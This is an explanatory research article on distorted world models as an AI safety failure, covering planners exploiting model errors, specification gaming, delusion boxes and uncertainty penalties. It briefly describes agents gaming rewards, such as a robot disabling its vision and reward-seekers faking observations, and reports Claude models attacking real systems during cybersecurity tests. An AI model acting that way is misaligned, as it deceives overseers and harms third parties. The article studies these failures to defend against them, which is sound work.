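# Distorted world models as a safety failure: how false or unrepresentative knowledge can defeat an AI system's goals, safeguards and value specifications

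## What is a distorted world model, and how does it differ from a wrong goal?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that chooses its own actions depends on a goal, which ranks possible outcomes, and a world model, which is whatever in the system represents how things are and what would follow from its actions. Much of the writing on AI safety concerns systems that pursue the wrong goal. A distorted world model is a separate fault, in which the model differs from reality in ways that change what the system does. The system can then do serious harm even if its goal is exactly what the designers intended, just as a conscientious nurse can harm a patient by giving a drug from a mislabelled bottle. The same fault can keep a safeguard, such as a shutdown rule or a limit on where the system may act, from triggering. It can also make the system apply a definition of human values to the wrong things.

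"Distorted world model" is a description, not an established term. Statisticians, economists, decision theorists and machine-learning researchers have each studied parts of the problem using their own terms, which overlap in confusing ways.

### World models, explicit and implicit

In some systems, the world model is a separate component that engineers can identify. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it by what it computes. The system never sees the full state of its surroundings, so it compresses its history of observations and past actions into an internal state. Given that state and a candidate action, the model produces a probability distribution over what comes next, which can include the next observation, the reward and any safety cost. A planner runs this prediction forward for many candidate plans and picks the one with the best forecast. Because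 the model is separate, engineers can log its forecasts and compare them with what actually happened.

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and many software agents, usually has no such part. Its picture of the world is implicit. Some of it lies in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the rest depends on the context, the text the model is working from, including instructions, documents and tool output. If the instructions describe a live database as a test copy, that false statement can affect every later step, however good the weights are.

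It is unclear how far such a model has a world model in the stricter sense. Wang and colleagues accept that a broadly trained model may contain one, but they say general competence does not show that it does, since a system can write fluently about the world without predicting the effects of its own actions. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, defines a world model more loosely, as an internal representation that lets a system interpret its environment and anticipate how it may change. This definition covers both kinds of system. For either kind, "belief" means only what the world model represents as probable and makes no claim about inner experience.

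### How beliefs and goals enter a decision

The standard account of rational choice combines the two in one formula. For each action $a$, take every situation $s$ that might obtain, multiply its believed probability $P(s)$ by the value $U(a,s)$ of taking that action in that situation, and add up the results:

$$EU(a)=\sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

The agent then chooses the action with the highest total, its expected utility. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions behaves as if it followed this rule, with one probability function and one utility function. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) sets out this result in detail. Real AI systems approximate the rule at best, and we shouldn't expect to find a tidy $P$ and $U$ inside a neural network. The formula is still useful for distinguishing errors in $P$ from errors in $U$, because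 they are separate inputs and either can be wrong while the other is right.

In an invented example, a maintenance machine gains 10 for servicing an empty room and loses 1,000 if it starts work with a person inside. The true chance that someone is inside is 5%, but the machine's estimate is 0.1%, learned from logs of night shifts, when the building is nearly deserted.

| Action | Room empty | Person inside | Expected value at 5% (true) | Expected value at 0.1% (believed) |
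|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | +10 | −1,000 | −40.5 | +8.99 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Proceeding is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5 at the true probability of hurting someone, far worse than waiting. The machine proceeds because it puts that probability at 0.001 instead of 0.05, which makes the value 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = +8.99. Nothing is wrong with the machine's goal, since it assigns a heavy loss to hurting someone and weighs that loss correctly against a probability that is fifty times too small.

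An error's size matters less than whether it changes the decision. Proceeding is no longer worthwhile once the machine believes the chance of occupancy is above 10/1,010, just under 1%. A machine that put the chance at 2% would be wrong by a factor of 2.5 but would still correctly wait. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant relation among the available plans, such as which plan ranks as safest or which one the system selects. Every world model is inaccurate somewhere, so the term "distorted" is used here only for models whose errors change what the system does.

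### Missing, false and skewed knowledge

The maintenance machine was misled by skewed knowledge. Every entry in the night logs is true, and the estimate based on them is right for nights, so there is no faulty record to find and delete. Missing or false knowledge could have led to the same bad decision. For example, the machine's model might have had no variable for people, or its floor plan might have wrongly listed the room as a sealed store that nobody can enter.

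This is an example of unrepresentative knowledge, which is learned from a sample that differs systematically from the world in which the system acts. More data of the same kind makes the problem worse, because another million night records would only make the machine more confident in the 0.1% figure. A related idea is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system is trained and those in which it is used. Here, the machine was trained on night records but is used all day. Distribution shift can also occur when the training sample was representative, if the world changes after training.

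A misspecified model is a set of hypotheses that does not contain the truth, so no amount of data can lead the learner to it. Suppose the 5% is an average of 0.1% at night and 9.9% by day, with the machine working equal hours of each, and the learner can represent only a single rate for all hours. Balanced logs would lead it to estimate 5%, so it would always wait. That is safe, but the machine would pass up 8.99 on every night visit, and it could never learn that the rates differ. Some authors use the word more loosely. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) applies "internal model misspecification" to an agent that has wrong beliefs about how its actions work, whether or not it could have learned better.

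Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, puts a number on how badly one probability distribution predicts data drawn from another. With $P$ as the truth and $Q$ as the belief,

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_s P(s)\log\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}$$

The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same. For the room, it is about 0.21 bits per visit. Swapping truth and belief gives about 0.07, so the order matters. If the belief assigns zero probability to something that does happen, the divergence is infinite, which is one way to see why missing knowledge is so troublesome. But the measure doesn't account for stakes. If the loss for a person inside were 20 instead of 1,000, the divergence would still be about 0.21 bits, but proceeding would be the right choice.

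### Specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and hallucination

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorts machine-learning accidents by where the process went wrong. In one case, the designer writes down the wrong objective, and maximising it does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". In another, the objective is correct and would produce correct behaviour if the system had perfect beliefs, but poor data or an insufficiently expressive model spoils the result. (Between these, the paper places objectives that are correct but impractical to check often.) This division suggests asking whether the harm would go away if the system had the true facts. In the maintenance example it would, because the machine would wait if it had the correct figure of 5%.

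Specification gaming, in which a system exploits an unforeseen flaw in the objective its designers gave it, fails that test. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded for an environment free of messes and disables its own vision so that it finds none. The robot needs no false belief to do this. It correctly predicts that it will detect no messes without vision, and a more accurate world model would make it better at exploiting the reward.

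Goal misgeneralization is harder to distinguish from a distorted world model. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for a system that received correct feedback in training, keeps its skills in a new setting, and competently pursues something its designers did not want. In one experiment, an agent moved around a grid, gaining 1 point for each apple and losing 1 whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which protected it but earned no points. The agent trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not do this.

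Shah and colleagues explain this by a spectrum of goals that all fit the short episodes, from "prefer shields while monsters are present" to "prefer shields always". But an agent that wanted only apples would also hoard shields if it believed more monsters were coming. Their definition of goal misgeneralization does not rule this case out. It requires only that the system could quickly learn the intended task in the new setting and that its behaviour there fits some other goal, whether or not the system represents that goal internally. The maintenance machine arguably meets this definition too, since a little training on daytime logs would make it wait, and its present behaviour fits the goal "service every room, whoever is inside". A badly generalised goal still differs from a false belief in mechanism and therefore in remedy, because correct information fixes the belief but does not change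 the goal.

A language model hallucinates when it outputs a fluent statement that is false or that its sources don't support. A hallucination may never affect the model's actions, as with an invented reference in an essay, or it may guide them, as when an agent makes up a folder's purpose and deletes the folder on that basis. A model may also act for hours on a false assumption that it never writes down, which is not a hallucination because it never appears in the output.

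Whether a distorted world model counts as misalignment depends on the definition. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) collects definitions including one from Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, which concerns goals that are undesirable from a human point of view, and one from Joe Carlsmith, which concerns unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. The maintenance machine is not misaligned under either of these. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) would classify its case under "mistakes", where a system causes harm without knowing that it will, rather than misalignment, where the system knows that the developer did not intend the action.

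That report also gives a good reason to worry less about the whole subject. A system's mistakes involve no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should work about as well as it does for human error, and severe harm is less likely than from misuse or misalignment. This argument is sound for the cases it covers, but the report defines a mistake as a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm, which excludes a long plan built on a false premise. Testing also has to resemble use. If a team tested the maintenance machine at night, for example, it would pass almost every time.

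### Why behaviour alone does not separate a false belief from a bad goal

A thought experiment can easily give a system the true facts, but an observer who sees only what a machine does may be unable to tell which facts it already has. For example, a second maintenance machine might know that the chance of occupancy is 5%, but have a designer who set the loss for a person inside at 20 and the gain for an empty room at about 10.5. It values proceeding at 0.95 × 10.516 − 0.05 × 20 = +8.99, the same value the first machine computes. Both machines therefore proceed, the first because it has bad data, even though it values people's safety, and the second because it gives people's safety too little weight.

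*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) explains that such a match is possible for any two beliefs $\mu$ and $\tilde\mu$ that give every state some probability. Replacing $\mu$ with $\tilde\mu$ and multiplying the utilities in each state by $\mu(s)/\tilde\mu(s)$ keeps the product of probability and utility the same in every state, so every choice stays the same. For an occupied room, the factor is 0.001/0.05, or one fiftieth, which turns −1,000 into −20.

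A motion detector doesn't help distinguish the two machines either, if both give its readings the same weight. If the detector fires 90% of the time when someone is inside and 5% of the time otherwise, both machines stop when it fires and proceed when it doesn't, because the reading rescales the same products in each. Daytime logs would distinguish them, because the logs would move the first machine's estimate to 5% and stop it, while the second would proceed.

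Economists call this the identification problem. Baccelli illustrates it with a political expert who believes a candidate will win an election, but thinks his victory would be so disastrous that no winnings could matter to her afterwards. She has no reason to bet on him, so anyone who infers her opinion from her bets will get it wrong. The usual workaround is to assume that money is worth the same to her whoever wins. Savage himself conceded in correspondence with the game theorist Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but chose to accept it.

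Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs evidence beyond choices. Tsakas tries to rely on choices alone by adding a second event. His example is a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover. Money is worth more to her if he recovers, so her bets on his recovery reflect both her beliefs and her desires. Suppose he then enters a drug trial with a 50% chance of getting the drug. Once his health is settled, she does not care which treatment he had, so her bets about the treatment reflect only her beliefs. Suppose these bets imply a 60% chance that he had the drug if he recovers and a 20% chance if he does not (the figures are invented). Weighted by her probability of each outcome, the two must average to 50%, so her overall probability of recovery is 75%. Her probability that he recovers if given the placebo is then 60%, which is the belief she held before the trial came up. The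 method still needs an assumption about what she cares about, but this assumption is easier to defend.

Research on inferring goals from behaviour has the same problem. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward an agent seems to pursue from its actions, normally assuming that the agent knows what those actions do. Reddy and colleagues showed that if the agent is wrong about this, its actions can be nearly optimal given its beliefs, and the method infers the wrong reward. They addressed this by first estimating people's beliefs from tasks with known goals, then using those estimates to infer unknown goals. With 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the estimated beliefs explained the players' moves better than the game's real physics did. A single task was not enough, because any behaviour on it could be explained by assuming that the player expects every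 move to lead straight to the target. Human observers also face this ambiguity. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), people were asked to explain the actions of an agent whose knowledge was in doubt. False beliefs and preferences both scored higher as explanations than inconsistency over time, both among these participants and in a formal model.

Many language models write out a chain of thought, reasoning text that precedes an action or answer, and this text is one kind of evidence for whether a harm came from a false belief or a wrong goal. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) uses it to decide whether a computer-operating agent planned a harm or caused it by mistake. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), the instructions for an automated judge make the verdict depend only on what the AI understood. If an AI uses an override code that stops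 a rescue, the act is judged harmful if the AI knew what the code did, and not harmful if it thought the code confirmed that help should go out. Such verdicts are only as reliable as the link between what a model writes and what drives its actions. This link came into question in 2026, after Claude models attacked real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic, the models' developer, attributed the attacks largely to a false belief that the targets were part of an exercise. It later withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed, because those claims rested on what the models had written.

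## How can prediction errors turn a correct goal into harmful action?

The maintenance machine chose between two actions and had one probability wrong. Many planners compare thousands of plans, and the world model's average error is a poor guide to how badly their choices can turn out, because they carry out only the plan with the best predicted outcome. A plan can rank first because it is good or because the model overestimates it, and a wider search finds more overestimated plans.

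### Why the chosen plan tends to be overestimated

Suppose that every available plan is worth 0, and that the model's estimate of each one is off by an independent random error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An engineer who checked plans at random would find no bias, because the errors average out to zero. But the highest of 10 such estimates is about 1.5 on average, the highest of 100 is about 2.5, and the highest of 1,000 is about 3.2, even though the chosen plan is still worth 0. This effect is called the optimizer's curse. *Search or Scoring?* (2026), a study of why planners that work from images fail, links it to the way optimisers exploit the errors of a learned model.

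Searching does no damage here because there was no better plan to choose. It does damage when the model's errors are larger for some plans than for others. This is usually the case, because a learned model tends to predict less accurately where it had less data. Suppose 10 familiar plans are truly worth 1 each, and the model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose there are also unfamiliar plans, all harmful and truly worth −1, and the model's errors on these have a standard deviation of 1.

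| Unfamiliar plans searched | Best familiar plan appears worth | Best unfamiliar plan appears worth | Usual choice | True value of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.15 | 0.54 | Familiar | +1 |
| 100 | 1.15 | 1.51 | Unfamiliar | −1 |
| 1,000 | 1.15 | 2.24 | Unfamiliar | −1 |

The goal and the model are the same in every row, so more searching is enough to make the planner switch from a good plan to a harmful one.

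*CriticJEPA* (2026) describes the same pattern in learned world models, where optimising actions against the model can favour inputs unlike the training data, for which its predictions are wrongly optimistic. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls a planner "an adversarial consumer of its own model". A language-model agent that writes one plan and follows it does not search among plans, so the numbers above apply to it only if something generates many candidates and keeps the one that looks best.

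The effect also depends on errors that differ from plan to plan. If a model overrates every plan by the same amount, the ranking stays correct. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found something close to this when it compared the returns several planners predicted with the returns they received. All of them overestimated their return by about 2, and at the shortest planning horizon the errors ranged only from 2.05 to 2.19. The paper attributes this shared optimism to the way it fitted its value estimates. It also looked for evidence that following the model's gradients, a more aggressive kind of search, exploits errors more than random sampling does, but found none for a planner that combined the two.

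### An experiment in which longer planning made plans worse

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect directly. In their Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms to reach a position shown in a goal image. A published world model called DINO-WM predicts where a sequence of actions would lead. The planner draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted end is closest to the goal, draws new sequences resembling those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. Normally only the final plan is used, but Tian and colleagues executed the plan from every round in a simulator, on 148 problems.

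The planner's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after the standard 30. When the planner ran for 60 rounds, the rate fell to 28%. The predicted cost kept falling throughout the standard 30 rounds, so the plans were improving by the planner's own measure. On all 61 problems that allowed a comparison between a working plan and a later one that failed, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost.

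The problem came from the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored position labels said it moved one. The model learned both rates, and its error on held-out data looked normal. It predicted that an action would change the agent's position by half the true distance, and the search found oversized actions that exploited this error. Further training on corrected labels raised the success rate from 39% to 82%. The same training on the faulty labels reached only 42% on a sample of 50 problems, so the improvement came from the correction rather than the extra training.

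Wall was one of the worst cases. Tian and colleagues tried 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. The failures on Wall were harmless because the agent only ended up on the wrong side of a simulated wall. The experiment shows how a search can replace a good plan with a bad one even when the goal is correct, but the harm depends on what the bad plan does.

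Many planners partly defend against prediction errors by executing only the beginning of a plan, checking the result and planning again. On Wall, the standard version also stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse, and it solved 88% of the problems by the second plan. On Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a block, it reached 70%. Replanning can only help if the agent can still correct the effects of its first few actions, as when it has walked to the wrong side of a wall. It may not be able to restore a database it has deleted.

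### How small errors add up over a long plan

Planning further ahead increases the number of plans to search. With 10 possible actions at each step, there are 1,000 three-step plans and 10 billion ten-step plans. Predictions also become less reliable further ahead, because the model uses its prediction for one step as the starting point for the next.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives a limit on how far a model's predictions can drift from reality as errors accumulate. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next state at any step. After $t$ steps, the predicted and true distributions over states overlap by at least $(1-\delta)^t$. If $\delta$ is 1%, the guaranteed overlap is about 90% after 10 steps but only 37% after 100.

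To turn this into an error in value, suppose that the model knows the rewards exactly and that each lies between 0 and 1. A discount factor $\gamma$ gives a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $\gamma^t$, so roughly the next $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps count, a number known as the effective horizon. If $V$ is the true value of following some policy (a rule for choosing actions) and $\hat V$ is the value the model predicts, then

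$$|V-\hat V|\le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

With $\delta$ at 1% and an effective horizon of 10 steps, the error is at most 0.83 out of a maximum value of 10. With a horizon of 100 steps, it can reach about 50 out of 100. The simulation lemma, the older bound that Lobel and Parr improved on, allows an error of 99 in that case, which is almost the full range. An agent that picks the best policy according to its model can fall short of the truly best policy by up to twice the bound, because the model's estimate may be too low for that policy and too high for the chosen one.

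These are worst cases, but they can happen. Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches their limit exactly. The system actually stays in a rewarding state forever, but its model predicts a small chance at every step of moving permanently to a worthless one. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the error in the simulation lemma grows with the square of the effective horizon, and gives this kind of growth as the reason some methods keep their predicted sequences below about 10 steps.

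A planner can tolerate large errors in the estimated values of policies if it still ranks the policies correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is actually better. The paper proves that, for any set of policies that allows small continuous adjustments, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies correctly or they all have equal value, either in the model or in reality. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies does not avoid this.

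That sounds worse than it is, because the reversals may be tiny. The paper also shows that the model and reality cannot disagree by more than $\varepsilon$ in each direction as long as

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}<\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}}$$

If $\delta$ is 1% and the designer can accept reversals of up to 1, this allows an effective horizon of just under 10 steps. For just under 100 steps, $\delta$ would have to be 0.01%, so planning ten times further ahead requires a model a hundred times more accurate. The proofs cover only finite sets of states and actions. They show that a reversed pair of policies exists, but not that a particular planner will find it.

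Some researchers doubt that the accumulation of small errors is the main problem. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that when long predictions go badly wrong in practice, the likely cause is a one-step error that is not small in the sense the theory requires. A model that misplaced little probability at each step would mostly keep producing realistic observations.

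Prediction errors can also fade over successive steps. In *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, a single-author preprint from the company SovereignAI Security Labs, Parmar (2026) altered the first observation given to a small recurrent network with randomly initialised weights. The alteration was the most damaging one of a fixed size, so it represents an attack rather than a natural mistake. Parmar divided the resulting error by that of a network without memory, which received a fresh alteration at each step. The ratio was 2.26 at step 1, about 1 at step 2 and 0.021 at step 5. In a variant with random elements, it was 0.65 at step 1.

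The preprint presents this as evidence of "trajectory-persistent" attacks, but the measured ratios do not meet its own definition, which requires a ratio far above 1 after the first step. Reward also fell very little over 30 steps, by about 0.0009 on a total of roughly −0.51. The experiment is better evidence that whether errors compound depends on the system. A single early error soon fades in a network whose internal dynamics shrink disturbances.

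### Discounting predictions that the model is unsure of

If a planner is drawn to the parts of its model with the largest errors, an obvious remedy is to score plans lower when their outcomes are uncertain. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) recommends this for any powerful agent with an imperfect world model. He warns that without this penalty, the agent will have an "emergent and unsafe incentive" to find and exploit the prediction noise in the weak parts of its model. The paper is mainly about corrigibility, which means that an agent does not resist when authorised people change its goals. Holtman gives the warning as a design remark without a formula, and his simulations do not test it because the simulated agent predicts its toy universe perfectly.

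A method published the same year provides a formula. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, considered agents that learn from a fixed set of past records and can't collect new experience to correct their mistakes. For an action $a$ in state $s$, MOPO replaces the predicted reward $r$ with

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ estimates how wrong the model may be about the action's outcome, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that counts. If $\lambda=2$ and $u$ is the error's standard deviation from the earlier table, the score of the best of 1,000 unfamiliar plans falls from 2.24 to 0.24, while that of the best familiar plan falls only from 1.15 to 0.95, so the planner again chooses the good, familiar plan.

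Yu and colleagues prove that if $u$ is never smaller than the model's true error, and $\lambda$ is large enough, the penalised prediction never exceeds what the policy will actually earn. The penalty this requires can be large. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, their general formula sets $\lambda$ at 99, so an estimated error of 0.01 incurs a penalty of 0.99, almost the largest possible reward. The guarantee also requires a $u$ that does bound the error. In their implementation, $u$ is a heuristic based on the variance that the learned models predict, and the proof doesn't cover it.

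MOPO outperformed earlier methods on the standard tests of its time, but later assessments are mixed. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports, at second hand, that it often fails to match expert performance even when its data includes expert examples. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two related methods, MOReL, which trains several models and cuts a predicted sequence short when they disagree strongly, and COMBO, which builds on MOPO with stronger guarantees of improvement. According to Parmar, COMBO makes conservative value estimates without estimating uncertainty explicitly. One reason to try this, Wang and colleagues note, is that COMBO's developers had found cases where explicit uncertainty estimates were unreliable enough to hurt performance.

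The penalty fails when the model is confidently wrong. If the model's standard deviation for the unfamiliar plans in the table were also 0.1, the best of them would still score 2.04 after the penalty, and the planner would choose it. Disagreement between several models is a common way to estimate uncertainty, but models that learn from the same faulty records can all make the same mistake. In the maintenance room example, every model trained on night logs would predict that the building is nearly always empty, so an agent that asks for help only when it is uncertain would not ask.

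In the Wall experiment, Tian and colleagues penalised disagreement among five versions of the world model, which raised the success rate from 39% to 61%, compared with 82% when they corrected the labels. Confining actions to the range of the training data raised it to 52% but lowered success on two other tasks. The bad plans were also hard to recognise from the model's predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predicted cost scored 0.51 at telling failing plans from successful ones. For all but one of the failing plans, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real image would be.

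The paper's own remedy checks for contradictions instead of uncertainty. A small extra network estimates the total action needed to get from one predicted state to the next, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't add up to that amount. This reached 76% on Wall without corrected labels, but brought no significant gain in the six combinations that rarely lost a good plan. It can only catch false predictions that don't fit the planned actions, so errors consistent with those actions could go undetected.

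Another option is to restrict the search to actions near those of an existing policy, as *Back on Track* (2026) does. This reduces exploitation of the model but does not eliminate it.

### The path from an error to an action

The survey by Wang and colleagues divides the path from data to action into six stages. The faults in this table are illustrative, and several are based on the survey's example of a robot approaching a hidden obstacle.

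| Stage | What the system does | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data and observations | Collects training data and current readings | The data show no outcomes for a dangerous action |
| 2. State and memory | Builds a picture of the present situation | An obstacle drops out of memory once it is hidden |
| 3. Dynamics and imagination | Predicts what each action would lead to | The model predicts a clear path |
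| 4. Evaluation and planning | Scores the predictions and selects a plan | The search picks the path through the obstacle |
| 5. Action and control | Turns the plan into commands | A delay leaves too little time to stop |
| 6. Feedback and update | Records what happened and may retrain the model | The log lists the action the system proposed, not the one a safety override substituted |

Wang and colleagues assign a failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety went wrong. By that rule, the Wall failures belong to stage 1, where the labels were false, even though the error appeared in the stage 3 predictions and caused harm through the stage 4 search. If a model's uncertainty estimate correctly marks a prediction as unreliable but the planner doesn't use it, the fault lies in stage 4, and a better world model would not fix it. A fault in stage 6 can be especially persistent.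 For example, a system that retrains on the log in the table would learn that its dangerous proposal had led to the safe result that the override produced.

The strongest evidence that a prediction error causes harm would come from closed-loop tests, in which the system's actions change what it observes next. According to the survey, such tests, mostly in simulation, support the claims that planning exposes systems to their models' errors and that policies trained to respect a safety limit can still exceed it. But a crash at the end of a test doesn't show which stage failed first, and studies of real systems often lack the intermediate records needed to tell. A run without collisions shows only that the tested situations didn't expose a gap in the model, which may still fail to represent some hazards.

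The survey also notes that few of the studies it covers measure a model's confidence about hazardous actions together with the risk of the plans it leads the planner to select. A model can be well calibrated on average, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and still be overconfident about the plans the planner ranks highest. Monitoring a system while it runs may also detect a problem too late. In one experiment that Wang and colleagues describe, a world model's prediction errors revealed unexpected forces on a real quadcopter, but the experiment did not establish that they did so early enough for the aircraft to recover.

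## What goes wrong when values are defined in terms of what the system has learned?

In the Wall experiment, the goal was a picture of the right position, and only the forecasts were wrong. Designers can't express most important goals as pictures, because these goals refer to people, health or damage, which the system has to learn to recognise. An error in the world model can then change both what the system expects to happen and what it counts as a good result. Designers have a reason to accept this risk, because a goal that depends only on the system's observations also has a serious fault.

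### Goals defined by observations

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), imagined a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and the world. The agent writes a program that the box uses to change what the agent observes. They asked which of four idealised agents would use the box. All four learn about their environment and plan as well as possible, but differ mainly in what they maximise.

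| Agent | What it maximises | Uses the box? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A reward signal that is part of its observations | Yes | The box can show the highest reward at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Early achievement of a goal defined by its observations | Yes | The box can show the goal as achieved sooner than real actions could achieve it |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes | The box can show a sequence that is easy to predict |
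| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Not consistently | The output of its own program teaches it little |

Suppose that the highest reward is 1, and that the reward-seeking agent averages $\bar r$ without the box and assigns probability $p$ to the box existing. Its expected reward per step is at least $p$ if it uses the box and at most $p\bar r+(1-p)$ if it doesn't, so it uses the box once $p>1/(2-\bar r)$. An agent that averages 0.5 without the box needs to be only two-thirds sure that the box exists, and one that averages 0.9 needs to be 91% sure.

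Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments", not all of which are full proofs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers a version that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

The box doesn't have to give the agent a false belief, despite its name. The reward-seeking agent knows what the box does and can leave the rest of its observations untouched, so its use of the box is specification gaming. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are worse off because they have to replace their view of the world to get what they maximise.

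### Goals defined over a learned model

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) proposes a three-step method to avoid this by scoring the state of the world as the agent's model represents it.

1. The agent learns a model from its history $h$ of actions and observations. Among candidate programs $q$, it picks the one with the highest $P(h\mid q)\,2^{-|q|}$, where $|q|$ is the program's length. This favours short programs that make the history likely.
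2. An algorithm searches the learned model for structures that match a specification from the designers. If the goal is that John Smith should be healthy, the specification might include his name, address and photographs, and the algorithm has to find the parts of the model that represent him and his health.
3. The agent computes utility over those structures. It usually can't be sure of the hidden state, so it averages over every possible sequence $z$ of the model's internal states:

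$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

In one of Hibbard's two examples, the world contains an on/off variable that takes a new random value every four steps. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the variable's current value. If it watches the variable, it can predict three values out of four and guess the other, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it switches on a delusion box, it can make the variable appear to have any value, but it can no longer observe the real one, and its average falls to 0.5. It therefore leaves the box off.

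More generally, such an agent has a reason to keep its observations accurate, because it needs them to estimate what it is trying to affect. Hibbard notes an exception for a fully predictable world, where an agent with a perfect model gains nothing from further observation. He supports the method with examples but offers no proof for a broad class of agents.

He also concedes that the second step can fail, because the specification may match nothing in the learned model or may match several things. If there is no match, the agent either fails or keeps looking. The paper assumes that a matching algorithm exists but doesn't explain how to build one. A wrong match is more dangerous than no match, because the agent can then confidently pursue the wrong goal.

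A short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013), adds that the method needs an accurate model. Its example is a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) repeats the example and makes the general point that errors in the model cause errors in the utility function.

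The pistol example is a case of bad forecasting, which would endanger an agent with any goal. An error in the utility function can do harm even when the forecast is right. For example, a warehouse robot might correctly predict that a heavy load will crush a sleeping worker, but have a model that groups the worker with the sacks he is lying on. If its specification of "person" matches only upright, moving figures, the robot assigns no loss to crushing him.

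Better information could fix this, but only if the agent recomputes its utility function as its model improves. Hibbard recommends that it do so, but notes that the agent judges every plan by its present utility function, and may calculate that removing the mechanism for updating that function would serve it better. In the 2012 paper he had proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent would never choose to change its utility function. Under those assumptions, the agent won't swap a correct function for an easier one, but it may also keep a mistaken one. One of his proposed solutions is to have a first system learn the model without acting in the world, and only then give the model to a second system that acts.

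### When a better model no longer contains the goal

Even if a goal matches something in the system's model of the world, the match may not survive a change in that model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, leaving the goal with no obvious meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean the agent's model of what exists.

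His solution is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one and reuse the old utilities. The translation $\phi$ can be uncertain, so a new state $s$ may correspond to several old states $s'$ with different probabilities. Its utility is the average

$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_{s'}\phi(s'\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

To find $\phi$, de Blanc also looks for a translation $\psi$ in the other direction, and chooses the pair that lets each model imitate the other as well as possible. Let $T^x$ hold a model's probabilities for the next state after action $x$, and let $A$ hold its probabilities for what the agent observes in each state. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new, he minimises

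$$\sum_x D_{KL}(T_1^x\|\psi T_0^x\phi)+D_{KL}(A_1\|A_0\phi)+\sum_x D_{KL}(T_0^x\|\phi T_1^x\psi)+D_{KL}(A_0\|A_1\psi)$$

The first term is small if the agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get what the new model predicts. The second term compares the two models' predicted observations. The last two terms repeat both checks in the other direction.

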